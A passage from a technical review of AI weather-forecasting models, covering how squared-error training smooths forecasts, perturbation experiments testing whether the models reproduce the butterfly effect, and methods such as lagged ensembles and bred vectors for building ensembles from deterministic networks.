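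Short waves reach this break-even point after much smaller shifts, and they are the first to become unpredictable. Subich and colleagues extend their argument to each spatial scale and find that squared error is lowest when the strength of the forecast features, relative to real ones, equals their correlation with reality. Zhang and colleagues' saturation times then imply that a true conditional mean would lose nearly all features smaller than 200 km within about three days, and those smaller than 1,000 km within about ten. Garg and colleagues ran ten AI models from 30 starting dates and found that every architecture trained on mean squared error lost energy at fine scales.

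The smoothing comes from the training objective, so a different objective can remove it. Let $a_f$ and $a_o$ be the amplitudes of the forecast and observed features at one scale, and let $c$ be the correlation between them. Their squared error is

$$(a_f - a_o)^2 + 2\,a_f a_o\,(1 - c)$$

Shrinking $a_f$ reduces the right-hand term, so training on squared error favors flattened forecasts. Subich and colleagues replaced $a_f a_o$ with the larger of $a_f^2$ and $a_o^2$, so that weakening a forecast no longer lowers the penalty for misplaced features. After they retrained GraphCast with this change, it represented features as small as 160 km at close to realistic strength, compared with 1,250 km before. A single run of such a model shows one plausible future at nearly full strength, but it gives no probabilities and loses the RMSE advantage of averaging.

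### Where real AI forecasts lie

The derivation above assumes that the network is trained at the lead time in question. Microsoft's Aurora comes close to this because, as Vonich and Hakim note, it was trained on the errors of a ten-day forecast. GraphCast and AIFS Single were trained only on forecasts of 6 hours to 3 days, and they reach day ten by repeatedly using their own output as input.

Over six hours the large-scale flow is almost fully predictable, so its conditional mean is nearly a real state of the atmosphere. At the next step the network moves only that state forward, rather than averaging the outcomes of all the states that were possible after six hours. Because weather is nonlinear, the two procedures give different results. Training over several steps brings them closer together, since the network is then also penalized for errors up to three days later and can reduce them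 by forecasting closer to the average. Subich and colleagues found that temperature features about 400 km across became weaker at longer lead times as they extended the training of a 1-degree version of GraphCast from 6 to 72 hours. Brenowitz and colleagues link such multi-step training to poorer ensembles.

At day ten, a forecast from a model trained on these short ranges lies somewhere between a realistic run and the true conditional mean, depending on the scale. Vonich and Hakim cite an ECMWF evaluation in which GraphCast's ten-day forecasts had only 7% less activity than the analysis. The conditional mean in the worked example has 50% less, or 23% less with the more generous correlation. GraphCast is therefore much nearer to a realistic run by this overall measure, though its finer features have faded far more. The smoothing also does not increase steadily with lead time. In Vonich and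 Hakim's forecasts, GraphCast regained activity after about 15 days and varied more than the real atmosphere after 25 to 30 days, which they suspect is a sign of the model becoming unstable.

A single, partly smoothed map is hard to interpret. A moderate low at day ten could be a faithful forecast of a moderate low, or a weakened version of a deep one whose position is uncertain. In a true conditional mean, weak features would at least indicate that little was predictable, and in a realistic run, a storm would have a plausible depth, though perhaps in the wrong place.

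## Experiments that perturb AI weather models

Showing how quickly a model's forecasts diverge requires more than one forecast. An experimenter makes several copies of the same analysis, adds a different small disturbance to each, runs the model from all of them and measures how far the runs drift apart. If the model contains no random step, the disturbances cause all the differences between the runs. A physics-based model run from the same starting states provides the reference.

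The usual measure is difference kinetic energy (DKE), the variance of the wind across the members:

$$\mathrm{DKE} = \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v)$$

Here $u$ is the east-west wind and $v$ the north-south wind. Experimenters average this quantity over the globe, often at 300 hPa, about 9 km up. Some use half the sum, which does not affect the growth rate. Because DKE depends on the square of the wind differences, a DKE that is a quarter of the correct value means the members' winds differ by half as much as they should. DKE measures disagreement between forecasts rather than their error, so a model can have the right DKE and still forecast badly.

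Adding disturbances as large as the errors in a real analysis to a model's initial state shows whether an ensemble made with the model would spread properly today. Making them a thousand times smaller instead tests for the butterfly effect in Lorenz's 1969 sense, in which small-scale errors grow so fast that improving the analysis eventually stops improving the forecast.

### Pangu-Weather against a physics-based model

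Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. All forecasts started on 26 June 2021 and ran for three days. They chose that date because thunderstorms developed over North America in the following days. They added five perturbations from ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations to the analysis, once at full size and once at 0.1% of full size. They left out singular vectors and random changes to the model.

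ICON ran on a 20 km grid and, for the tiny perturbations, also on a 2.5 km grid, which is fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. The 2.5 km experiment had only five members and covered only three days because it took 1.3 million processor-core hours, compared with 16 for a Pangu-Weather experiment.

With full-size perturbations the two models behaved similarly. DKE in ICON grew at 1.7 per day, so the wind differences doubled about every 20 hours. In Pangu-Weather DKE fell during the first day, mostly because the first use of the 24-hour network smooths away much of the detail below about 500 km, and then grew at 2.2 per day. After three days ICON's DKE was 1.9 times Pangu-Weather's, so Pangu-Weather's spread was about 27% smaller. The two models' maps of where the members disagreed had a correlation of 0.56.

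ICON and Pangu-Weather responded very differently to tiny perturbations. In ICON, differences grew extremely fast for the first few hours, and growth slowed to the ordinary rate after about two days. In Pangu-Weather, difference kinetic energy (DKE) only tripled in three days, much as it had with full-size perturbations, and it grew in nearly the same places. It ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's, so the wind differences were about 300 times smaller than they should have been.

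### Fast growth that came from the processor

The earlier test used only Pangu-Weather, a model from 2023. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated it with Aurora, GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet 2 and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations of motion for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for clouds, rain and radiation. GenCast uses random noise to create its ensemble members, so Selz and Craig kept the noise the same and varied only the starting states. They also ran ICON on 40 km and 80 km grids, because AI forecasts are smoother than their grids suggest and an 80 km ICON run is about as smooth as the AI forecasts.

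The experiments tested for six signs of the butterfly effect. Tiny initial differences should grow extremely fast at first, in areas of rain, at the smallest scales a model can represent, and in a pattern unlike that of an operational ensemble. Air flowing out of storms should drive most of the growth, and there should be a limit to how far ahead a better analysis can extend the forecast. No AI model showed all six signs. The physics-based model ICON reproduced them at least qualitatively, even at 80 km, so smoothness alone does not explain why an AI model would lack them.

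Some AI models did show fast early growth, but it depended on the hardware. When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet 2 and NeuralGCM from graphics processors (GPUs) to ordinary processors (CPUs), the fast growth vanished. In GraphCast, the differences shrank by a factor of about five. GPUs run these models with less precise arithmetic, and the rounding errors can exceed the perturbations under test. The resulting noise covered the map evenly instead of matching the pattern of rainfall.

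To look for a predictability limit, Selz and Craig ran 45-day ensembles with ten sizes of perturbation, from 100% to 0.1% of today's analysis errors, and measured how long difference kinetic energy (DKE) took to reach a quarter of its saturation level. Shrinking the perturbations at first lengthened this time in every model. In ICON, the gains diminished below about 10%.

| Model and processor | Fast early growth | Limit implied by 45-day runs |
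|---|---|---|
| ICON, 20 to 80 km grids | Yes | 12 to 13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, GPU | No | None |
| Aurora, GPU | No | None |
| FourCastNet 2, CPU | No | None |
| NeuralGCM, CPU | No | None |
| FourCastNet 2, GPU | Weak, from noise | Unclear |
| GenCast, GPU | Weak, from noise | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM, GPU | From noise | About 17 days |
| GraphCast, CPU | From noise | About 17 days |
| GraphCast, GPU | From noise | About 15 days |

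If Pangu-Weather and Aurora were right, forecasts could reach any range, given a good enough analysis. Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are more reliable on this question. Vonich and Hakim had taken a more favourable view of AI models in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), though their later results cast doubt on that view. The main weakness of Selz and Craig's evidence is that both of their studies used a single start date and five members. The differences they report for tiny perturbations are so large that more dates would be unlikely to reverse them, but the 27% shortfall for full-size perturbations could easily vary from day to day.

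### Networks trained on incomplete data

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the cause is coarse-graining, meaning that the training data leave out small scales, fast changes or whole variables. For example, ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km, and a network with a 24-hour step receives only one state a day.

They tested the idea on three systems. For the real atmosphere, they trained a network modelled on Pangu-Weather on 1-degree ERA5 data, then ran 16-member ensembles from one date a month in 2020 and 2021. They also trained three kinds of network on output from PlaSim, a simplified global climate model. The third system was Lorenz 96, a toy model of the atmosphere, here with eight slow variables and 32 fast ones for each.

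In ERA5 and PlaSim, large perturbations grew at similar rates in the networks and the physics-based models. Tiny perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, but far more slowly in every network. These results extend Selz and Craig's finding to two years of dates and to a system whose governing equations are fully known.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to forecast backwards in time. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences in the atmosphere, so a physics-based model run in reverse magnifies them and soon becomes unstable. The ERA5 network still kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. A network could do this only if it had learned a smoother, more nearly reversible system than the real atmosphere.

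Lorenz 96 allowed a cleaner test, because the experimenters could choose exactly what to leave out. They trained twelve networks of the same design with squared error, six to forecast and six to run backwards in time. They gave some networks only the slow variables and others all 264 variables. The training states were 1, 5 or 10 steps of the numerical solver apart.

- The networks with slow variables only showed no butterfly effect, even when they saw every solver step.
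- The network with all the variables and every step showed rapid growth that was faster for smaller perturbations. Its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network with the least data.

Less data could help by slowing the growth of errors. Under the usual conversion of one model time unit to five days, tiny errors in the slow variables doubled about every 4 hours in the true system, every 3 hours in the network with complete data, and every 30 hours in the network with the least data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network with so little data learns the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without carrying along the errors in the fast ones. They think this is a major reason for the accuracy of AI forecasts.

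Part of the loss of skill may come simply from the training task. Predicting 264 variables with the same network is harder than predicting only the eight slow ones, and the training gives those eight little weight. After a single solver step, the network trained on all the variables made errors in the slow variables about seven times as large as those of the network trained on the slow variables alone. A step corresponds to only 36 minutes, too short for chaos to explain a gap of that size.

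### Pangu-Weather at four step lengths

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a leading AI model made up of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its developers intended the shorter steps only to fill the gaps between the longer ones, and nobody had reported running the 1-hour and 3-hour networks continuously. All four were trained on ERA5 data on the same 0.25-degree grid, so they differ mainly in the time between training states.

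Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. In the 24-hour runs, perturbations grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. In the 1-hour runs, tiny perturbations grew fast, approaching the behaviour of ICON. These differences grew first at small scales and then spread to larger ones, as Lorenz's theory predicts.

To check for the processor noise that Selz and Craig had found, the team used full single-precision arithmetic and confirmed that unperturbed runs of Pangu-Weather stayed identical. They also left out latitudes above 60 degrees, where the model can become unphysical when it runs freely at short steps. However, the 1-hour network produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, and its fastest growth did not necessarily occur where it rained. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth butterfly-like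 but do not call it the real butterfly effect.

### Errors from a model's own output

The poor skill at 1-hour steps could instead come from errors unrelated to the atmosphere's chaos, which the network can add each time it processes its own output. To reach day two, the 1-hour network does this 47 times and the 24-hour network only once.

Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, studied this process in versions of Aurora that they adapted to individual regions, with most of the analysis on the area around Taiwan. They describe the error $e_t$ after step $t$ as

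$$e_t \approx \left(J_g + J_\epsilon\right) e_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

The term $\epsilon_t$ is the new error that the network would make even from a perfect input. The matrix $J_g$ describes how the real atmosphere amplifies a small difference, and $J_\epsilon$ describes how the network's error changes when its input is slightly wrong. The formula holds while errors are small. It shows that, besides chaos, a long forecast can go wrong because each step adds a new error and because the network may amplify earlier errors too much.

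From the second step on, the network also receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, which makes its errors larger and the next input even less like the training data. Cai and Lin trained a simple classifier to tell ERA5 states from the model's one-step forecasts, using the model's internal representation of each. It was right almost every time, although the maps looked the same to the eye. When Cai and Lin approximated a forecast made in one long step, error grew considerably more slowly than in the usual rollout.

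The proposed remedy was to let the network make one forecast step and then train it to continue correctly from that output. In the Taiwan region, this cut the mean absolute error on day seven by 12% to 14% for four main variables. The reduction was only 1% to 5% for a version already trained on chains of its own forecasts, as GraphCast and AIFS Single are, so this problem is probably already partly fixed in operational models. The experiments also covered only regions, so the percentages may not carry over to global models.

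Such errors can be common to all members of an ensemble. If every member drifts away from reality in the same direction, the error of the ensemble mean grows but the spread does not, so the ensemble becomes under-dispersive even if perturbations grow at the right rate. Cai and Lin ran no ensembles, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Errors from feeding Pangu-Weather's output back in as input could explain much of the skill it loses at 1-hour steps. They explain less well why nearly identical runs diverged at small scales first and large scales later.

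### Conditional mean or missing data

Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data and the training objective. An ERA5 state differs from the true atmosphere by roughly as much as a full-size perturbation, so the training data contain no examples of how a much smaller error develops. Training on squared or absolute error makes the network predict something close to the conditional mean, which a tiny perturbation barely changes, so the two forecasts stay close.

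Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject the conditional mean as the main cause. They trained their Lorenz 96 networks on squared error, and small perturbations still grew rapidly once the training data were complete. GenCast and a similar model that they trained on PlaSim blur their forecasts only slightly, yet small perturbations do not grow rapidly in either. The group also found that the failure does not require errors in the analysis, since networks fail in the same way when trained on coarse-grained PlaSim and Lorenz 96 output, which comes straight from a numerical model.

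The Lorenz 96 result is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that learning the conditional mean suppresses rapid error growth. When the data contain every variable, the present state fully determines the next one, so the conditional mean is the correct answer and training on squared error has nothing to average. Averaging begins when information is missing, as it is after coarse-graining. The "average effect" of the fast variables that the slow-variable networks learn is itself a conditional mean. The experiment therefore shows that squared error does not suppress rapid growth by itself, but squared error and coarse-graining may still suppress it together.

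GenCast is stronger evidence because its training objective rewards realistic samples rather than averages, yet it still fails the test. Aurora, which was trained on far more data than the others, and NeuralGCM, which includes physical equations, also fail. Together, these results make it unlikely that a larger network or a different design would restore the effect. Selz and Craig consider the most obvious remedy to be training on ensembles that a physics-based model has run from tiny perturbations. They expect this to have little practical use, because the network would work only for perturbations of the size it had seen in training.

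### Four models built to produce ensembles

All these tests impose the perturbations from outside the model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four models that create their own spread with random noise: FourCastNet 3, AIFS ENS, GenCast and NeuralGCM-ENS. It compares 50 members from each with IFS ENS over five days, starting on the same day in June 2021 that Selz and Craig used. Because the models generate the spread themselves, it is about as large as in a real forecast.

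At wavelengths of 4,000 km and longer, spread in the AI ensembles developed much as it did in IFS ENS. FourCastNet 3, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS started with less spread than IFS ENS but matched it after about 12 hours, and their spread then grew at the same rate. GenCast, which gives its first output at 12 hours, matched IFS ENS from that point.

At 400 km, the starting perturbations of IFS ENS are already saturated, so its spread was at its maximum from the beginning. The same was roughly true of three of the AI ensembles. NeuralGCM-ENS started with DKE more than ten times lower and did not catch up. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI models have difficulty reproducing the rapid initial growth of small-scale errors. Their direct evidence is NeuralGCM-ENS, since the spread of the other three AI ensembles had almost no room to grow at 400 km. NeuralGCM-ENS may have behaved this way because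 its grid is coarse and one part of its training objective ignored waves shorter than about 500 km.

Chen and colleagues also found that the energy of small-scale winds rose over time in AIFS ENS and GenCast but fell in IFS ENS. They suspect the cause is the two AI models' noise, which is independent from one grid point to the next. Some of the small-scale spread may therefore be noise rather than alternative weather.

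Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared GenCast with IFS ENS over a year of forecasts from 2021, as *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes. According to Chen and colleagues, that study suggests that GenCast's spread grows too slowly at the very largest and very smallest scales. The result for the largest scales seems to conflict with the close match on one day in June, but the year of forecasts is stronger evidence because spread is an average property and one start date gives little information about it.

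### From the first days to day ten

The absence of the butterfly effect in AI models matters little for a ten-day forecast made today. Analysis errors would have to fall to around a tenth of their present size before rapid error growth from small scales dominated the average forecast. With errors at their present size, forecasts started from slightly different conditions diverge at similar rates in AI and physics-based models after the first day or two.

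The initial loss of spread in Pangu-Weather is a more relevant fault, and a rough calculation shows its size. If DKE is 1.9 times too low on day three and then grows at ICON's rate of 1.7 per day, the ensemble lags by

$$\frac{\ln 1.9}{1.7} \approx 0.4 \text{ days}$$

or about 9 hours. By day ten the growth has slowed and the ensembles are approaching their ceilings, so a lag of 9 hours would leave only a small gap. For the tiny perturbations, where DKE was 100,000 times too low, the same formula gives nearly 7 days. Someone who used Pangu-Weather to estimate what a near-perfect analysis would be worth would therefore be badly misled.

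Some days may be exceptions. Selz and Craig name large thunderstorm systems over North America and tropical cyclones that turn into midlatitude storms, both of which sometimes precede unusually poor forecasts for regions downstream. Small-scale errors could already matter in such cases, and an AI ensemble that misses their growth would understate the uncertainty when it is greatest. The tropics could also differ, because convection plays a larger part there. Nobody has yet tested either possibility in these experiments.

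The experiments provide little direct evidence about day ten. Selz and Craig's main comparisons stop after three days, Chen and colleagues' after five and Cai and Lin's after seven. The 45-day runs continue past day ten, but they show when spread reached a threshold, not whether it matched the forecast error. An ensemble's spread can grow at the right rate for three days and still be too small on day ten if the ensemble's smooth fields limit how large the spread can become or its members share the same drift. Detecting this requires comparing spread with error over many real forecasts.

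## Ensembles assembled from deterministic AI models

A deterministic AI model returns the same forecast every time it starts from the same analysis, so making an ensemble requires changing something between runs. Operators can perturb the analysis, as ECMWF does for IFS ENS. They can also build a lagged ensemble by combining forecasts that started at different times but describe the same moment. Developers can train the network several times from different random weights and run every copy, which is called a multi-checkpoint ensemble because each saved set of weights is a checkpoint. This method represents uncertainty about the model, whereas the other two mainly represent uncertainty about the starting state.

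*Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (Scher and Messori, 2020) is an early comparison of four ways to build an ensemble from a neural network. The network was small and forecast only the height of the 500 hPa surface over the Northern Hemisphere. Scher and Messori tried adding random noise to the starting state, perturbing it with singular vectors calculated from the network, randomly switching off parts of the network, and retraining it. With every method, the ensemble mean beat the unperturbed forecast. Retraining helped most, although it supplied at most 20 members, compared with 100 for the other methods. However, the network was much less skilful than physics-based models, so the ranking might not hold for GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

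### Lagged ensembles

Comparing AI models as ensembles is difficult because perturbations that suit one model may not suit another. Brenowitz and colleagues avoided this problem with lagged ensembles, which have no perturbations to tune and need only an archive of single forecasts. They estimate that one weather field from one member takes up 70 GB over 600 start dates, so a 50-member ensemble would need 3.5 TB for that field alone.

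Let $x(t, t')$ be the forecast for time $t$ from a run that started at $t'$. The lagged ensemble for a nominal start $t'$ consists of nine runs spaced 12 hours apart:

$$x_m(t, t') = x(t,\; t' - 12m \text{ hours}), \qquad m = -4, \dots, 4$$

The earliest run starts 48 hours before $t'$ and the latest 48 hours after it. Because each run lasts ten days, all nine cover the target time only at nominal lead times of 2 to 8 days. The ensemble for day eight therefore mixes runs with actual lead times of 6 to 10 days. Forecasters could not issue this ensemble at $t'$, because four of the runs start from analyses that do not yet exist. An operational version would have to use only runs that start no later than $t'$, and with the same spacing its members for day ten would have lead times of 10 to 14 days.

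Brenowitz and colleagues used runs that started every 12 hours from 2 January to 29 October 2018 and scored them against ERA5. To check the method, they compared a lagged ensemble of IFS forecasts with ECMWF's operational ensemble at day five. The CRPS of the two ensembles rose and fell together from date to date. The lagged ensemble scored better on average, as expected because some of its members start later.

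GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had lower single-run RMSE than the IFS, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. As lagged ensembles, the three models had nearly equal CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE. The small differences in ensemble-mean RMSE narrowed with lead time, and Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for 500 hPa height at many lead times. The models' relative performance was similar with three members instead of nine.

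The spread-error rule helps explain why GraphCast's lead disappears. If a model's members are interchangeable with the real weather, averaging nine of them reduces the RMSE to $\sqrt{(1 + 1/9)/2}$, or 75%, of a single member's. If a model's single forecast is already the conditional mean, averaging gains nothing. GraphCast's forecasts lie between these two cases, so they already had part of the gain that the other models got from averaging. GraphCast also had less spread than the other models for a given ensemble-mean error.

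This does not show how far a GraphCast ensemble would fall short in operation. The newer members of a lagged ensemble are more accurate than the older ones, so the ideal ratio of spread to error need not be 1. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore compared the models with the lagged IFS ensemble, and avoided calling any model under- or over-dispersive based on the ratio alone.

### Longer training rollouts and internal resolution

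GraphCast and Pangu-Weather differ in many ways besides their training. To isolate the effect of the training rollout, Brenowitz and colleagues trained one design, NVIDIA's Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), which represents the atmosphere as waves on a sphere. They trained it first to predict a single six-hour step, for 80 passes through the data, and then on chains of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps (about three days), saving a version at each stage. NVIDIA had released the 11-step version as FourCastNet v2-small.

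They scored each version as a lagged ensemble. For temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, the RMSE of single runs fell substantially as the chains grew longer. CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean improved much less, because spread fell relative to error at every stage. In the lagged IFS ensemble, spread and error stayed roughly equal.

The longer chains remove variance because the average of the possible outcomes minimizes expected squared error over several days. *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theory and from several models' forecasts. In *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS*, Alexe, Lang and colleagues at ECMWF attribute excessive smoothing in the deterministic AIFS to squared-error training out to 72 hours. The later versions in the SFNO experiment had also trained for longer overall, which could explain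 some of the drop in RMSE but is less likely to explain the steady loss of spread.

The spread of a lagged ensemble also depends on the network's internal resolution. To save memory, many AI models compress their 0.25-degree input onto a coarser internal grid. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather compress it by a factor of 4, to about 1 degree, and the standard SFNO by a factor of 6. Brenowitz and colleagues trained SFNO with factors of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. For several weather variables, less compression gave the lagged ensembles more spread relative to their error. A network that cannot represent small features internally also cannot carry differences between members at those scales. Reducing compression can therefore restore spread without changing the training objective. However, it did not significantly improve forecast skill, and the uncompressed version took 89 hours to train on 64 graphics processors,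 compared with about 7 to 8 hours for the others.

### Perturbing Pangu-Weather

Anyone who wants a real forecast from the latest analysis has to perturb it. Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, compared three ways of doing this with Pangu-Weather. They ran 50 members from 00 UTC on every day of 2022 and scored them over Europe out to 186 hours, or 7.75 days. The perturbations came from the following sources:

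- **Gaussian noise.** Each grid point received independent random noise, scaled to 0.1% of the variable's standard deviation.
- **Random fields.** Each perturbation was the scaled difference between two ERA5 states from the same month in different years, so it had the large, connected patterns of real weather.
- **IFS ENS starting states.** Pangu-Weather began from the 50 perturbed states that ECMWF had made for its own ensemble.

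The table gives the average CRPS for temperature at 850 hPa, in degrees.

| Lead time | IFS ENS | Pangu-Weather, random fields | Pangu-Weather, Gaussian noise | Pangu-Weather, IFS ENS starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours to 2 days | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 2 to 5 days | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| 5 to 7.75 days | 1.33 | 1.39 | 2.01 | 2.04 |

All three methods understated uncertainty. The ensemble spread was clearly smaller than the error of the ensemble mean for temperature, and it was also too small for wind near the ground. Random fields came closest to the right spread and were fairly well calibrated for 500 hPa height.

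Gaussian noise probably failed because it was small and had no structure. Noise of 0.1% has to double about ten times to become as large as normal variations in the weather. This would take more than eight days, longer than the whole test, at the 20-hour doubling time that Selz and Craig measured for full-size perturbations in ICON. FourCastNet's developers had used noise 300 times larger for their model, but Bülte and colleagues found in early trials that the small value worked better for Pangu-Weather.

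The failure of the IFS ENS starting states is more surprising, because they include ECMWF's singular vectors, which are perturbations chosen to grow quickly. In Pangu-Weather, the spread shrank during the first 24 hours, similar to the initial loss Selz and Craig had seen. Bülte and colleagues think the random fields grew faster because their patterns were larger. These results support the suspicion that perturbations tuned to a physics-based model can be wrong for a neural network.

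However, part of the poor score comes from systematic differences between ECMWF's operational starting states and ERA5, on which Pangu-Weather was trained and against which Bülte and colleagues scored it. Forecasts from the IFS ENS states had a strong negative bias in 2-metre temperature and 500 hPa height, which raises the error without affecting the spread. Scoring against ECMWF's operational analysis might change the ranking.

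Perturbing the initial conditions also doesn't account for the network's own errors. IFS ENS accounts for model error by varying its physical formulas. A deterministic network has no such formulas, but an ensemble can use copies of the network with different weights.

### Bred vectors and 29 copies of a network

The Huge Ensembles project combined perturbed starting states with separately trained networks. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared three sizes of the SFNO network using the lagged-ensemble test. The largest, with 1.1 billion weights and a compression factor of 2, had the best ratio of spread to error and kept the most fine detail. They trained it only on single six-hour steps because multi-step training reduces spread.

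For the starting states they used bred vectors, a method that the American Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) formerly used. It finds disturbances that grow quickly by letting the model amplify them. Mahesh and colleagues add smooth random noise to the 500 hPa height of the state 12 hours before the forecast begins, then run the network for one step with and without the noise. The difference between the two results is the new perturbation. They rescale it to a fixed size and add it to the next state, six hours later, then repeat the procedure there and once more at the starting time itself. With $f$ for one step of the network, $x_k$ for the state in round $k$ and $A$ for the target size, each round computes

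$$\delta_{k+1} = A\,\frac{f(x_k + \delta_k) - f(x_k)}{\lVert f(x_k + \delta_k) - f(x_k) \rVert}$$

With each round, the parts of the noise that the network damps fade, and the parts that it amplifies come to dominate. After the first round, the perturbation covers all 74 variables, with patterns that the network has generated. Mahesh and colleagues set $A$ for each variable to 0.35 times the RMSE of the network's two-day forecast, or about 0.4 degrees for 2-metre temperature and 0.5 metres per second for 10-metre wind. They rescale the two hemispheres separately so that neither dominates, then add the final perturbation to the analysis for one member and subtract it for another.

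To represent uncertainty in the model, the ensemble uses 29 copies trained from different random starting weights. In all, 34 copies were trained, each taking 16 hours on 256 graphics processors, but the spread at day five stopped increasing at about 29. Each of the 29 copies runs twice, once with a bred vector added to the initial conditions and once with it subtracted, which gives 58 members.

In tests on 52 start dates in 2018, the 29 copies alone, all starting from the same analysis, had too little spread in the first days. Bred vectors with a single copy gave too little spread around days three to five, when errors in the model begin to matter. Combining the two brought the spread closer to the right level at both stages, and the separate copies brought the ratio of spread to error towards 1 at longer lead times.

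### Calibration of an ensemble that still blurs

Mahesh and colleagues tuned the ensemble on 2018 and tested it on 732 start times in 2020. In the first days its spread was too small for every variable except 500 hPa height, but by day ten the ratio of spread to error was approximately 1 for all the variables they show. The ensemble was still less accurate than IFS ENS for temperature, humidity and 500 hPa height. By CRPS, its forecasts of these were about as good as IFS ENS forecasts made 12 to 18 hours earlier. It matched IFS ENS for the east-west wind at 10 metres.

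The individual members are smoother than ERA5 from the start because the networks were trained on squared error. However, their power at each spatial scale stays constant for all 15 days, whereas GraphCast and the deterministic AIFS lose detail as the forecast goes on. Mahesh and colleagues attribute the constant power to leaving out multi-step training. The ensemble mean does become smoother with time, much as the IFS ENS mean does, with a marked loss of power at wavelengths near 1,000 km around days three to five. This indicates that the members increasingly place ordinary weather systems in different locations.

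Blurred ensemble members can still have enough spread overall because most of the variance in quantities such as temperature and 500 hPa height comes from large weather patterns, which the networks reproduce at close to full strength. Fine detail contributes so little to the total that the global ratio of spread to error can be near 1 even when there is too little spread at small scales. That shortfall might matter to someone concerned with the peak wind in a narrow storm, though a user interested in the weather across a continent may not notice it.

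The ensemble still falls short in some ten-day forecasts of extremes. In summer 2023, its probabilities of unusually warm weather, defined as the warmest 5% for the time of year and day, were about as reliable as those of IFS ENS at both five and ten days. In the winter of 2021 to 2022, its ten-day forecasts of strong wind and unusual cold were close to IFS ENS for probabilities up to 50%, but they were overconfident above about 70%, meaning the extremes occurred less often than forecast. Such confident forecasts made up less than 1% of cases for temperature and less than 0.1% for wind.

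### From 58 members to 7,424

In the second stage, *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) ran 256 members from each of the 29 copies, or 7,424 in all, on each of the 92 days of summer 2023. Each run lasted 15 days, or 60 steps. The paper concentrates on day ten because the spread matched the error by then and the ensemble mean was still more accurate than the seasonal average. In the 2020 tests, the RMSE of the ensemble mean reached that of the seasonal average at about day 15. Beyond that point, comparing the forecast with the weather on particular dates is of little use, and the important test is whether the members vary as much as real weather does in that season.

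Increasing the ensemble from 58 members to 7,424 improved CRPS by less than about 5%. For a reliable ensemble of $M$ members, the expected CRPS is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_M = \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)\mathrm{CRPS}_\infty$$

where $\mathrm{CRPS}_\infty$ is the score of an unlimited ensemble from the same model. At 58 members the excess is only 1.7%, so more members can do little for the overall score. They do help with estimating the chance of rare extremes. They cannot correct a spread that is too small, however, since running a badly calibrated model 7,424 times only gives a more precise picture of the wrong distribution.

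### Which results reach day ten

*On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2025) tests perturbed initial conditions out to day ten, but for only two events, the floods in Pakistan and the heatwave in China in August 2022. The team made 50-member ensembles with three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, SFNO and FuXi. They compared Gaussian noise with two versions of bred vectors, using a scaling factor of 0.35 throughout, and kept each model's weights the same for all members. Bred vectors gave the most realistic spread and the best probabilistic scores, but still fell short of IFS ENS. The models captured the extreme heat better than the extreme rain.

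| Source | Models | Longest lead time scored | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brenowitz and colleagues | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, SFNO | 8 days | Global, January to October 2018 |
| Bülte and colleagues | Pangu-Weather | 7.75 days | Europe, 2022 |
| Almeida and colleagues | GraphCast, SFNO, FuXi | 10 days | Two regions, August 2022 |
| Mahesh and colleagues | SFNO, 29 copies | 15 days | Global, 2020 |

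Extending the Brenowitz results from day eight to day ten is a small extrapolation. The oldest members of that ensemble are already ten-day forecasts, and GraphCast's advantage in single-run RMSE was still growing. The unpredictable share of the weather, which multi-step training suppresses, is also larger at day ten.

The Pangu-Weather results are harder to extend to longer lead times. If the spread is too small because the perturbations began too small or shrank on the first day, the shortfall should narrow as the spread approaches the limit set by natural variability. If the network's maps are too smooth, that limit is too low and the shortfall will remain. The test ended before day eight, too early to tell which applies. For temperature at 850 hPa, the CRPS of the random-field ensemble stayed about 5% to 7% worse than that of IFS ENS in all three lead-time groups, so those scores show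 no clear trend.

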